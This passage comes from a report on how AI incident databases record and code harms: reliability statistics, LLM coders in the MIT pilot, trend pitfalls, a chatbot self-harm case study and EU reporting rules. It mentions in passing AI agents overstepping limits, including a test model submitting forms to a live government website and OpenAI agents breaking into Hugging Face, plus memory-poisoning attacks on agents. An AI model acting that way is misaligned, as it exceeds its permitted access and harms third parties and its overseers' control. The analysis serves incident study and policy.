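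| Access | The lawyer could file a draft that nobody had checked | The assistant could link an account to a new email address | The model could reach the live website |
| Worst credible outcome | The judge relies on the precedent and wrongly rules against the other side | A buyer uses the account to defraud its followers | Officials waste time on 20 incomplete applications |
| Barrier that held | The opposing lawyer looked up the precedent | None against the takeover; unknown for later fraud | Unknown; nobody had processed the applications when reviewers found them |
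| Harm type | Financial: the other side paid for the extra checking | Loss of control over the account | None reported |
| Severity | Minor | Moderate | Not applicable |
| Number affected | One client | One account holder | None reported |
| Certainty of the harm | High | High for the takeover; unknown for later fraud | Medium |

A full record would repeat the first three rows for each party and the last four for each type of harm.

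The visa applications have almost nothing in the harm rows, but an engineer would still learn from them that a model under test could reach a live government website. The barrier is unknown, so it would be useful to ask the State Department whether its staff would have rejected the incomplete forms within seconds. If so, even "waste time" may be too strong a description of the harm.

### What kappa measures

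A record like this is less useful if two coders would fill it in differently. The simplest measure of agreement is the share of records to which both coders give the same code. But two people who guessed would also agree on some records, so researchers often use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance would produce, and a negative value means less. Suppose two coders sort 100 incidents into "intentional" and "unintentional". The table gives two possible results:

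| | Intentional incidents are common | Intentional incidents are rare |
|---|---|---|
| Each coder's total of intentional incidents | 50 | 10 |
| Both coders choose "intentional" | 40 | 0 |
| Both coders choose "unintentional" | 40 | 80 |
| Observed agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.60 | −0.11 |

In the last column, the chance that both coders pick "intentional" is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, and the chance that both pick "unintentional" is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. The coders agree on 80% of the records, but they never both code the same incident as intentional. Publishing only the 80% figure would make a database's intent field look much more reliable than it was.

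For ordered scales such as severity, researchers can use a weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements between coders more than small ones. In the common quadratic version, the penalty grows with the square of the distance between ratings, so ratings of 1 and 4 are penalized nine times as much as ratings of 1 and 2. By one convention, kappa values from 0.21 to 0.40 are "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial", and above that "almost perfect".

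### The MIT pilot

In June 2026, the MIT AI Risk Initiative reported a test of the coding behind its incident tracker. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the source reports for 10 incidents and coded them independently, using the same instructions as the language models. Their weighted kappa was 0.31 for severity and 0.56 for the EU AI Act's risk level, which runs from minimal to unacceptable. The risk level is a legal category, so agreement on it is weak evidence of how well the reviewers would agree on intent or harm.

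The severity result comes from 100 ratings of ten incidents, each rated on ten harm types. That is much less evidence than 100 separate incidents would provide, because one vague article could affect all ten ratings of an incident. The risk level had only 10 ratings, and the researchers warn that changing one incident would move the simple agreement rate by 10 percentage points and could move kappa by more. The researchers chose one incident from each of seven risk areas and three more from the most common areas, so the sample wasn't random.

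The pilot doesn't report agreement on intent separately. Its "causal" score pools three codes per incident: who or what caused the harm, when, and whether the outcome was intentional. If the reviewers had agreed on the first two codes for all 10 incidents but on intent for only four, the pooled agreement would still have been 24 out of 30, or 80%. All eight language models in the pilot scored well above the human score on these causal codes, but that doesn't show that any of them codes intent well.

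The models differed more on the other codes. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemma 3 27B and Kimi K2.5 exceeded the human score for severity by the widest margins. But Gemma, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview had negative kappas for the EU risk level. Gemini was the only model clearly above the human score for the broad area of risk, though. Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 were the strongest overall, and the only two to match or beat Claude Sonnet 4, the tracker's model at the time, on nearly every taxonomy.

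When the researchers ran each model three times on the same incidents, Opus 4.6 was the most consistent, averaging 94% across the taxonomies, and Haiku 4.5 was the least, averaging 69%. If a database used an inconsistent model, an incident's code could change even though nobody had learned anything new about the incident. Consistency doesn't measure accuracy, however, since a model that rated every harm "negligible" would be 100% consistent.

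The researchers then tried to fix the EU risk codes. They had Opus 4.6 read the models' explanations for their ratings and propose five clarifications to the instructions. With all five, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human score on every taxonomy. The researchers developed the clarifications on the same 10 incidents they used to test them, so some of the improvement may not carry over to new incidents. They plan to keep a separate set of human-coded incidents for later checks.

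The human score also isn't directly comparable with the models' scores, because the researchers compared the two reviewers with each other but compared the models with the codes the reviewers settled on after discussion. Suppose the reviewers agree on 60 of 100 ratings and settle the other 40 by adopting each reviewer's rating in 20 cases. Each reviewer then matches the final codes on 80 ratings, although they matched each other on only 60. A model that matches the final codes on 70 would beat the "human" score of 60 while doing worse than either reviewer. A fairer test would compare both the models and additional human coders with the final codes.

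### Higher agreement on other labels

Allmendinger and colleagues got much better results from a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. Their November 2026 study compared AI incidents with the risks that companies disclose to American investors. On 100 incidents, the model's codes had a kappa of 0.92 against those of a human coder. That figure covers four labels:

- the type of risk, such as discrimination or a security vulnerability;
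- who suffered the harm, such as an individual, an organisation or society;
- where the harm arose, whether in the system's capabilities, its interaction with people or its wider effects on society;
- which organisations provided or deployed the system.

None of these labels covers intent, potential harm or severity. The result is good evidence that a model can identify the company behind a chatbot and the kind of risk involved, but it is little evidence about whether the model could judge what a hacker wanted. The comparison included only one human coder, so we also can't tell whether two people would have agreed as closely.

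A second model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, independently coded a 10% sample, and the researchers repeated the comparison three times. The agreement between the two models varied by label:

| Label | Kappa between the two models |
|---|---|
| Type of risk | 0.88–0.90 |
| Provider of the system | 0.86–0.92 |
| Who suffered the harm | 0.76–0.83 |
| Where the harm arose | 0.73–0.80 |
| Deployer of the system | 0.66–0.84 |

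Reliability was lowest and its range widest for the deployer, which is another reason not to record "the deployer's intent" without naming the party. The real reliability may be lower than these figures because the same company trained both models, and they may share some mistakes.

The study comes closer to separating potential from realized harm in its coding of company filings. Opus 5.5 recorded whether each passage described a harm as possible, as having happened elsewhere, or as something the company had experienced. A person who coded 100 passages without seeing the model's answers agreed with it at a kappa of 0.89 across the labels. Filings are probably easier to code this way than news articles, since lawyers tend to write "could" about harms that haven't happened.

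Bieringer and colleagues tested their own format on a smaller scale. Three of them coded five incidents, and they measured the overlap between the coders' answers with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared answers by the total number of distinct answers. If one coder lists "financial loss" and "property damage", and another lists "financial loss" and "privacy", the index is 1/3. The average for the five incidents was 0.71, and the values ranged from 0.65 to 0.78. ChatGPT's agreement with the human coders was lower, at around 0.55.

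The Jaccard index isn't corrected for chance, so the 0.71 can't be compared with the kappas above. The coders had helped to write the format, so outsiders might well agree less. Even so, they disagreed most about harm, perhaps because two of them had much less experience with it than the third. Realized harm ought to be the easiest of the three questions to answer, so this isn't a promising sign for intent and capability.

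None of these tests gives a separate figure for intent, apparent aim or worst credible outcome, so they don't show how reliably coders would fill in those rows of the illustrative record.

### More fields, more blanks

One objection to a longer record is that nobody will complete it. Some experts who reviewed Bieringer and colleagues' format called it bureaucratic, and complained that reporters wouldn't know some of the requested facts or wouldn't want to share them outside the company. The researchers replied that an organisation can use a subset of the fields, but it is still unclear which ones should be mandatory.

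A legal duty to report wouldn't fill every gap. Paeth and colleagues point out that a developer may not know how a customer has modified its system, and that somebody may have destroyed the logs. Logs can also expire. The EU AI Act requires them to be kept for at least six months, but Pustozerova and colleagues warn that an attacker who slowly plants false information in an agent's memory might go unnoticed for longer.

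These are good reasons to let coders enter "unknown", but not to remove the fields. A coder who doesn't know how bad a near miss could have been has the same problem when assigning a single severity score, but the score hides the uncertainty. A separate code for "withheld" would also help, because a company that doesn't know how many accounts it lost needs better logs, whereas if it knows and won't say, a regulator may need to insist that it disclose the number.

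Reporters can also complete a record in stages. Under Sidhu and colleagues' template, a reporter marks each report as initial, follow-up or final, and a shared ID number links the reports. The first report needs only what the reporter can reasonably provide, such as the system involved, the main types of harm and the suspected causes. Reporters mark dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown. For the stolen Instagram account, Meta could have reported the takeover and the assistant's permissions on the first day, added the number of affected accounts later, and waited to report the hackers' motives until the police had identified someone.

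The database should keep earlier versions of each record, so that a researcher who used Anthropic's first explanation of the Claude intrusions can see when the company withdrew it.

### Confidence labels and double coding

A longer record also gives coders more opportunities to disagree, but it may remove some disagreements. The three coders who rated the stopped scam 1, 3 and 4 would probably have agreed on separate entries for the money lost and the money at risk. To test this, researchers could have two groups code the same 100 incidents, one using a single severity field and the other using the separate fields, then compare the agreement within each group.

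Coders will still disagree on some entries because the evidence is thin, and a confidence label can flag that uncertainty. In *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor describe a taxonomy called GMF, for goals, methods and failures. Coders label each entry "known" if they are nearly certain of it and "potential" if they have above-average confidence. They also attach the supporting passage and briefly explain their reasoning.

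In one of the taxonomy's examples, Facebook translated a Palestinian man's "good morning" as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him. Any reader of the article can tell that the system's goal was translation, since "goal" in GMF means the system's function, not anyone's motive. It is less clear why the translation failed. An expert might suspect that the system had too little training data for the man's dialect, partly because other translation systems have failed for that reason.

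When experts had coded about the first 12% of the AI Incident Database, the labels were split roughly evenly between "known" and "potential". The "potential" labels were educated guesses, so an analyst who treated every label as fact would have been misreading about half of them. Paeth and colleagues note that later coders can upgrade a guess when new evidence appears.

Because coders look at the causes recorded for similar incidents before they choose one, an early mistake can spread. If someone wrongly blames a shortage of training data for one translation error, the next coder may do the same, and after ten such records the explanation would look well established. Analysts would be safer counting only "known" causes when they want to find out which causes are common.

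Pittaras and McGregor also treat disagreement between coders as a sign that an incident is hard to diagnose. To find such incidents, a database needs at least two people to code the same records independently. If a second coder spent 20 minutes on each record in a random 10% sample of the AI Incident Database's roughly 1,700 incidents, the work would take only about 57 hours. But the sample would include few incidents with rare codes. If only 10 incidents were catastrophic, for example, it would contain about one of them, so a second person should code all of the most severe cases.

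The editors should publish kappa for each field and keep both coders' original answers after they settle a disagreement. If the final record contains only "intentional, high confidence", a reader can't tell that one coder thought the event was an accident.

### Legal exposure

Companies may be reluctant to write down a worst credible outcome because a lawyer could later quote it in court. Careful wording reduces this risk. "The assistant could link an account to a new email address" is a fact about the product, while "our assistant was dangerously insecure" sounds like an admission. But a precise fact can also help someone who sues, so no choice of fields can remove the risk entirely.

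Reports can also reveal confidential information. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that someone could attack a company just to force it to file a report containing its secrets. They cite the Biological Weapons Convention, where fears about intellectual property led to under-reporting. European aviation is a more hopeful example, since its rules require reporting but also remove identifying details and protect people from punishment for honest mistakes.

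For AI agents, they suggest varying the detail depending on whether a report is for the public, people who need to reproduce the incident, or a court. They would avoid free text in standard reports and use categories broad enough for several incidents to share each one. This conflicts with the GMF taxonomy, where others need the supporting passage and the explanation to check a code. A database could resolve the conflict by keeping two versions of each record. In the visa case, investigators could see the model's messages and the forms it submitted, while the public version might contain only "AI agent, government website, no harm reported". Even that could identify Anthropic if no other company had reported such an incident that year.

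## How coding choices change trends

Even if coders agreed on every field, an analyst would still have to choose which events to count, and that choice can completely change a trend. The invented figures below describe two years of attacks that use AI. Here, a successful attack is one that causes harm.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded attacks | 100 | 300 | +200% |
| Attacks that caused harm | 40 | 45 | +12.5% |
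| Attacks that could have caused severe harm | 10 | 60 | +500% |
| Success rate | 40% | 15% | −25 percentage points |

A database that records only realized harm would show slow growth, while one that also includes failed attempts would show attacks tripling. A database that gives near harm the same severity level as actual harm, as CSETv0 did, could show six times as many severe incidents. All three would be accurate, but readers would get very different ideas of what had happened depending on which one they saw.

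The fall in the success rate may be smaller than it looks, because the rate depends on the number of failed attacks, which is hard to establish. Suppose that half of the failed attacks in year 1 went undetected, and that better monitoring caught all of them in year 2. Year 1 then had 120 failures, not the 60 recorded, so 40 of 160 attacks succeeded, or 25%. The success rate fell by 10 percentage points instead of 25. If monitoring in year 1 had caught only about 26% of the failures, the success rate wouldn't have fallen at all.

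Missing data distorts a trend much less if the same share is missing each year. If half of the failures went undetected in both years, the true success rates would be 25% and about 8%. The recorded rates would both be too high, but the analyst would still be right that the rate had fallen by more than half.

### Reporting, exposure and harm

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, argue that a raw count of incidents mixes three things: how likely an incident is to be reported, how much people use AI systems (exposure), and how often harm occurs per unit of exposure. Roughly:

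recorded incidents = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × share of harmful events that reach the database

If each of the three grows by 50%, the count more than triples, although each use of an AI system is only 50% more likely to cause harm.

Self-driving cars are a good example because the data is unusually complete. American companies must report certain crashes to the government, which recorded 537 in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Over the same period, the cars' estimated mileage grew from about 57 million to 187 million miles. The number of crashes nearly doubled, but crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4.

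The framework starts with a precise question that has four parts: the subject, the opportunity for harm, the risk event and the timeframe (SORT). For example, an analyst might ask how many American adults (subject) who received a call from a cloned voice (opportunity) lost money (risk event) in 2025 (timeframe). The analyst then estimates harm and exposure for two periods, using the best evidence available:

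- Tier 1: an authoritative source measures the quantity directly, as with crash reports.
- Tier 2: the analyst combines partial sources, such as a census and a survey about scam calls.
- Tier 3: experts give a plausible range.
- Tier 4: the analyst gives no estimate, because the experts can't agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100.

The final answer is only as reliable as the weakest estimate it depends on. Incident databases mostly provide a lower bound, on the reasoning that actual harm can't be less than recorded harm.

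The two trends together place the question in one of four categories, or in a fifth, "Unclassifiable", if the evidence is too weak:

| Trajectory | Exposure | Harm per unit of exposure | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising | Rising | Urgent investigation, possibly regulation |
| Mitigating | Rising | Falling | Keep monitoring in case safeguards fail |
| Concentrating | Falling | Rising | Protect the people still exposed |
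| Receding | Falling | Falling | Perhaps nothing new |

The invented attacks fit two of these categories, depending on how the risk event is defined. If it is an attack that causes harm, exposure triples while the harm rate falls from 40% to 15%, so the trend is Mitigating. If it is an attack that could have caused severe harm, the rate doubles from 10% to 20%, so the trend is Escalating. The framework doesn't determine which question matters more, but it requires the analyst to write the question down, so a reader can see that the two answers don't contradict each other.

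### Chatbots and self-harm

The main case study covers conversations in which American users sought support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. A conversation counts as a risk event if the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. Mengesha and colleagues compared 2024 with 2025.

In a first search of the AI Incident Database (AIID), a language model found two matching incidents in 2024 and 12 in 2025, and estimated how many instances of harm each one covered. The estimates totalled two for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Taken literally, these totals mean that harm grew at least 5,000-fold in a year.

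The researchers didn't take the original estimate literally and looked for a better one. They found no Tier 1 source, so they combined partial ones. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied this percentage to their estimates of all weekly American chatbot users, which were about 34 million in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.

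They also used OpenAI's tests of its own models to estimate how often the responses were undesirable. Their figures were about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% for the rest of the year.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in which users sought support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with an undesirable response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with an undesirable response | 60% | 33% |

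Exposure tripled and harm grew by a factor of about 1.7, so the final classification was Mitigating, with medium confidence. A trend can therefore be classified as Mitigating even when the absolute number of undesirable responses rises, as it did here by 1.6 million.

The researchers assumed that the true harm figures were probably between half and twice their estimates, and that the exposure figures could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction. They then drew many random values from these ranges and classified each draw. Of the draws, 58.6% were Mitigating, 31.6% Unclassifiable and 9.8% Escalating.

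Unclassifiable has a large share mostly because of a deliberate adjustment. With these inputs, the harm rate falls in about 82% of the draws and rises in about 14%. The method uses the difference, about 68%, as the total weight for the four trajectories and assigns the rest to Unclassifiable. This is a cautious choice, because if the harm rate rose as often as it fell, all the weight would go to Unclassifiable.

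The result also depends heavily on OpenAI's assessment of its own models, which the researchers applied to every chatbot. They calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the share of undesirable responses in that assessment, so exposure cancels out of the harm rate. OpenAI ran its tests on especially challenging conversations, so 60% may be too high for ordinary ones. Over the two years, OpenAI's share of users also fell from around 80% to 60%, so a growing part of the estimate concerned other companies' products.

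It is still reasonable to think that responses improved, because the change in OpenAI's results was large. But the most important uncertainty is whether other companies' chatbots improved as much as ChatGPT, and the 58.6% has little bearing on that. Companion chatbots, which are popular with teenagers, could have become worse while the average improved.

### What separate fields would have changed

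The 5,000-fold increase came from putting different kinds of information into one count. The AIID matches fall into three groups:

| What the record describes | 2024 | 2025 | Where the information belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person's suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts | 2 | 6 | Realized harm |
| A safety test in which a chatbot gave a harmful response | 0 | 3 | The system's tested abilities |
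| A wider pattern or warning | 0 | 3 | Exposure or potential harm |

If the records had included a field for realized harm, a search using it would have found two cases in 2024 and six in 2025. That is a threefold increase instead of a sixfold one, and both counts are small enough that a few extra newspaper articles could explain the rise from two to six.

The three safety tests are useful evidence about what the chatbots would do, but the testers weren't seeking help and the tests didn't harm them. An increase in such records could mean that chatbots had become more dangerous, or only that more people were testing them.

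Two of the three pattern records account for almost all of the 10,014 to 110,025. One was about OpenAI's statement on how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts. That number measures exposure because it doesn't show how many of those users got a harmful response. The other was about chatbot personas that seemed designed to promote harms such as suicide, which is evidence of potential harm. Neither number counts people who were harmed, so the total isn't a safe lower bound for harm. Treating it as one had little effect here because even 110,025 is far below the estimate of 4 million, but it would matter more for a question where the two numbers were close.

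The same distinction affects what "harm" means in the result. The 2.4 million and 4 million are conversations in which a chatbot responded badly, and many of them may have hurt nobody. The classification therefore measures the rate of dangerous responses, not the rate of suicides. To learn whether suicides became rarer per conversation, researchers would need a separate count of deaths and evidence that the chatbots contributed to them.

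### Attacks without a denominator

Mengesha and colleagues had less success with deliberate attacks. For cyberattacks on large financial companies, they used Verizon's data for the years ending in October 2024 and October 2025. Recorded breaches fell from 117 to 50, but their share of recorded incidents rose from about 87% to 96%.

The researchers think the apparent fall in attacks and their apparently near-perfect success rate mostly reflect how the data reached Verizon. Large companies probably deal with failed attacks themselves and call in outside investigators after a breach, so the failures don't reach Verizon. The mix of organisations that contribute data also changes each year. Across the whole financial sector, including companies of unknown size, breaches rose from 927 to 1,300. The researchers left the question unclassified because they couldn't establish the number of attacks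 or the trend in breaches.

The researchers reached the same conclusion about investment scams that use deepfakes. Complaints to the FBI about investment fraud of all kinds rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025, but nobody knows how many people saw a deepfake scam and ignored it. Their best guess is that exposure grew faster than losses. If so, people may have become better at recognizing these scams even though more people lost money.

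Banks and platforms could supply some of the missing data by publishing how many fraud attempts they stopped. Those counts would have to stay separate from completed frauds, or the extra reporting would look like a rise in fraud.

### Merging three databases

The number of incidents also depends on where one record ends and the next begins. The OECD's monitor (AIM) groups related articles within a four-day window, so it can count an article about a lawsuit over the same incident a month later as a second event. When Mengesha and colleagues searched AIM for the self-harm question, they found eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and articles about general patterns, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

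Allmendinger and colleagues had to solve this problem on a larger scale when they combined the AIID, AIAAIC and AIM. They did so in several steps:

1. They joined records that shared an AIID number or an article's web address.
2. A language model checked each AIM event that the other two databases didn't cover, and kept it only if harm had occurred and an AI system had contributed.
3. Software grouped records with similar text that were dated within 45 days of each other.
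4. A language model divided each group into separate incidents, treating later lawsuits and investigations as part of the original event.

Screening and merging left 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to early September 2026. Of these, 2,872 came from the AIID and AIAAIC, and 6,129 came only from AIM. When Mengesha and colleagues checked AIM earlier in 2026, it listed 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. That total of 14,530 is more than twice the 6,129 AIM-only incidents, although some of the missing events are counted under the other two databases.

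The model was instructed to keep records separate when a match was uncertain, because a wrong merge would erase an incident while a missed merge would only leave a duplicate. This rule is sensible for finding incidents but risky for counting them. If journalists write more follow-up articles each year, the number of duplicates will also grow each year, and the trend will be too steep.

The researchers also screened the databases unevenly. They removed AIM events without harm but did not apply the same check to the AIID and AIAAIC, whose definitions allow near or potential harm. The voice-cloning scam that a bank employee stopped could therefore count if the AIID had recorded it, but probably not if only AIM had. If all three databases had included a field for realized harm, the researchers could have applied one rule to every record.

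Later filters can change the results even more. Malicious use made up 43% of the 9,001 incidents. The study was about what companies tell investors, so its main analysis used only the 1,901 incidents that the researchers could match to a company's filings before and after the event. Malicious use made up 8% of those, largely because the records often didn't name a company behind the AI system. The same filter raised the share of system failures and other safety problems from 13% to 30%. Anyone who studied only the matched incidents could conclude that malicious use of AI was rare.

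Missing dates can also distort trends. The records gave a start date for the harm in only 4,276 of the 9,001 incidents. For the others, the researchers used the date in the database, which for AIM is the publication date of the news report. A harm that began in 2023 but reached the press in 2025 could be counted in 2025. The researchers checked that their results held under either date, but someone plotting incidents by year would need to repeat the check.

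The AIID's human editors sometimes deliberately record the same harm twice. In their guide, Atherton and McGregor allow one record for a whole campaign and another for an event within it, if both are independently useful. They tell editors to link the two as related incidents, so an analyst can find the overlap, but a simple total includes both.

### Which published trends survive?

The best-known trends come from the AIID and the MIT tracker that codes its records. Booth (2026) reported in the TIME article *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* that recorded incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. The total for 2025 had passed that of 2024 by October. Reports of malicious actors using AI had grown eightfold since 2022, while reports of AI-generated misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025.

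The total in the database has risen, but this is poor evidence that AI systems have become more dangerous per use, because exposure to AI and reporting of incidents have both grown. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AIID, told Booth that the increase partly reflects more media scrutiny.

Where editors search also affects the counts. In 2026, the AI Incident Database described concentrated searches of Balkan and other southeastern European news sources for incidents that editors had missed. Such searches make the database more complete, but a chart by country could then show a sudden increase in the Balkans even if incidents there had not become more frequent.

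Trends in shares are more robust than trends in counts, because general growth in reporting affects the numerator and denominator equally. MIT says the share of intentional incidents increased every year from 2021 to 2025, as did the share it attributes to humans rather than AI systems. The share involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation also rose. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of reported incidents. MIT classes about half of all incidents in the collection as intentional.

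The increase in documented malicious use probably reflects a real increase, even allowing for most of the problems above. If reporting alone explained the eightfold rise, a malicious incident would have to be eight times as likely to reach the database as in 2022, while coverage of discrimination grew much less or fell. Editors' searches and public interest in deepfakes could explain some of that, but probably not all. Tools for cloning voices and faces also became much better and more accessible over the same period, which is a plausible cause of a real increase.

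However, the trend is in recorded events, not losses. The AIID includes near harm, so some of the growth could come from failed scams. "Intentional" in the MIT taxonomy also means the outcome was expected, which covers more than a wish to harm. Nobody can calculate a success rate from these records, for the same reason that Mengesha and colleagues couldn't classify deepfake scams.

MIT also says that the share of incidents caused by an AI system's lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025. This trend is easy to misread because the share can fall while the number of failures rises. For example, if a database has 20 frauds and 80 system failures in one year, and 160 frauds and 120 failures a few years later, the share of failures falls from 80% to 43% even though their number rises by 50%. Readers therefore can't tell from the published trend whether AI systems fail more often,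 less often or as often as before.

The severity trends are the least reliable. An earlier version of the tracker, described by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, showed fewer "negligible" ratings each year for toxic and malicious content. But "negligible" also covers incidents with no reported harm of that type, so the share of "negligible" ratings would have fallen as deepfakes became a larger part of the database, even if a typical deepfake did no more damage than before. Human reviewers also agreed only modestly on severity.

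### Breaks in a series

A trend can also change because the method of measuring it changed. In its June update, the AI Incident Tracker (2025) replaced a severity scale of 0 to 10 with one of 1 to 5 and rewrote the definitions to make them less ambiguous. A 4 was below the middle of the old scale but is the second-highest level of the new one. Dividing the old scores by two wouldn't make them comparable, because the definitions had changed too. The tracker's developer made the scores comparable by reclassifying every incident with the new version.

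The MIT AI Risk Initiative tested eight language models in its pilot and plans to recode the full collection with a newly chosen model and revised instructions, which will create another break in the data. If it used the new method only for new incidents, any difference between the old and new models would look like a change in the incidents themselves.

A change in coding may already have affected some published figures. The automated codes on the AIID's website label 42% of 988 incidents as intentional, compared with about half in the current tracker. If the current figure covers 1,600 incidents and the older ones haven't been recoded, around 63% of the roughly 600 newer ones would have to be labelled intentional. The growth in fraud could explain that, but a revised model might also have changed the labels of some older incidents.

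The figures for the EU AI Act's highest risk level are also hard to compare. An earlier page from the MIT AI Risk Initiative reported that the "unacceptable" share had risen each year since 2022 and reached 4% in 2025. The current share across all years is 5%. Without the old codes, a reader can't tell whether the share was higher before 2022 or in 2026, or whether the coding changed.

Human editing also causes breaks in trends. Atherton and McGregor apply the October 2026 guide to new records and those under active revision, but don't require editors to research missing system names whenever they open an old record. The guide also has new categories, such as "AI coding assistants", and a chart of incidents in that category could rise partly because older records lack the label. Atherton and McGregor warn that merging two names for the same company can change its incident count without any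 new incidents, and advise researchers to note the date they downloaded the data.

Trends can also mislead when annotators have applied a taxonomy to only part of a database. When Paeth and colleagues wrote their paper, 214 incidents had codes from CSET's later harm taxonomy. A plot of those codes by year would mostly show which incidents the annotators had reached.

Counts for past years also change as editors find old events. Atherton (2026) reported in *AI Incident Roundup* that the AIID added 108 incidents between November 2025 and January 2026, including one from 2020. A later roundup by Atherton (2026) reported that it added 148 from May to July 2026. These figures show how many records the editors created in each period, not how many incidents occurred. Counts for the most recent months will usually be too low, which is why Mengesha and colleagues' search tool can leave out the latest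 three months.

Recoding old records is the best remedy for a change in a database's definitions or models. Before switching, its maintainers should also run the old and new methods on the same records. Suppose the old model codes 42% of 1,000 incidents as intentional and the new one codes 47%. If the intentional share then rises from 42% under the old model to 52% under the new one, the change of model accounts for about half of the rise. Keeping the old codes would let other researchers check this and reproduce earlier results.

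Recoding can't recover facts that nobody wrote down. If a 2017 article doesn't say who stopped an accident, the correct code for the barrier is still "unknown", even with a better model. Recoding also can't add incidents that the press never reported. It is much easier when the original record lists separate facts instead of a score, because editors can apply a new scale without rereading the articles.

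## How reporting laws use aims, potential harm and actual harm

Mandatory reports could supply facts that journalists rarely find, such as which safeguard stopped an accident. But companies only have to report events that meet a law's reporting threshold, and most thresholds in the new AI laws require actual harm. A person's motive matters in almost none of them and potential harm in only a few, so companies don't have to report many of the near misses that engineers would most like to study.

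### The EU's "serious incident"

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that causes one of four kinds of harm, either directly or indirectly. The wording closely follows the OECD's definition of a serious AI incident. Providers of high-risk systems, such as tools that screen job applicants, must report these incidents to national authorities. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 73* page sets these deadlines, which run from when the provider (or sometimes the deployer) becomes aware of the incident:

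| Result of the incident | Latest deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A "widespread infringement", roughly a breach of EU law that affects people in several member states | 2 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

A provider must report sooner if it establishes that its system probably caused the incident or, after a death, if it only suspects this. The first report can be incomplete. A provider may therefore have to report while the cause is still very uncertain, but only if somebody has suffered one of the listed harms or the system has infringed a law that protects people's rights.

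The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains how to apply the definition. A system caused a harm if the harm would probably not have occurred without the incident or malfunction. The link can be indirect, as when software misreads a scan and a doctor then chooses the wrong treatment. If the software is a medical device, however, Article 73 covers only infringements of rights, and separate rules cover injuries. Serious harm to health includes any condition that requires a hospital stay. Damage to property is serious if the owner can no longer use the property for its intended purpose, and the damage should exceed 5% of the purchase price.

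Infringement of rights is the only one of the four harms that the Act doesn't require to be "serious". The Commission would still make an infringement reportable only if it significantly interferes with people's rights on a large scale. It expects that without this limit, authorities would receive many reports that need no action. Its examples of reportable infringements include a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender.

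The definition of a widespread infringement includes potential harm, because it covers conduct that "has harmed or is likely to harm" people's collective interests. But the Commission interprets the two-day rule as applying only if the infringement is also a serious incident. Under that interpretation, likely harm can shorten the deadline for reporting a serious incident, but it can't make an event reportable.

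The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, has a lower threshold than the AI Act. It requires essential services to report an incident that has caused or "is capable of causing" severe operational disruption. Suppose an AI system corrupts a power company's control data, and an engineer switches to manual control in time to prevent a blackout. The company might have to report this under NIS2, but it wouldn't be a serious incident under the AI Act. Even a three-hour blackout might not qualify as an infrastructure incident under the Act, because the disruption must be irreversible, though the blackout would be reportable if it killed a patient at home.

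The Act doesn't require anyone to have meant harm, but the system's intended purpose matters. The Commission would require reports only when people used the system for that purpose or misused it in a reasonably foreseeable way. If a bank used a credit-scoring tool to choose employees, and the tool's provider could not have foreseen this, the resulting discrimination might not be reportable. A record that separates intended from actual use would help a lawyer decide whether it was, but the bank's motive would matter much less.

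None of these duties yet has much practical effect. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act, partly because technical standards were late. Under the amended *Article 113*, most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk start later. Article 73 was not postponed, but it has no high-risk systems to cover until those rules start. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the practical start dates on its page *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* as 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The page still lists the Commission's guidance as a draft.

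### General-purpose models and the Hugging Face breach

A different EU duty has been in force since August 2025. Article 55 of the Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. The voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines for these reports. It uses the same deadlines of 2, 10 and 15 days for the harms in the Act, and adds a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves).

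GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief, mentions that OpenAI notified EU authorities after its agents broke into Hugging Face. The most likely reason is the Code's cybersecurity category, under which a break-in can itself count as the harm, even if nobody is injured. Without this category, OpenAI would have had to decide whether the intrusion amounted to "serious harm to property", which is much less clear. Article 73 couldn't have required the notification, because the agents weren't a high-risk system and its reporting duty had no practical effect yet. However, a company can also notify a regulator as a precaution, so the notification doesn't prove that the rules required one.

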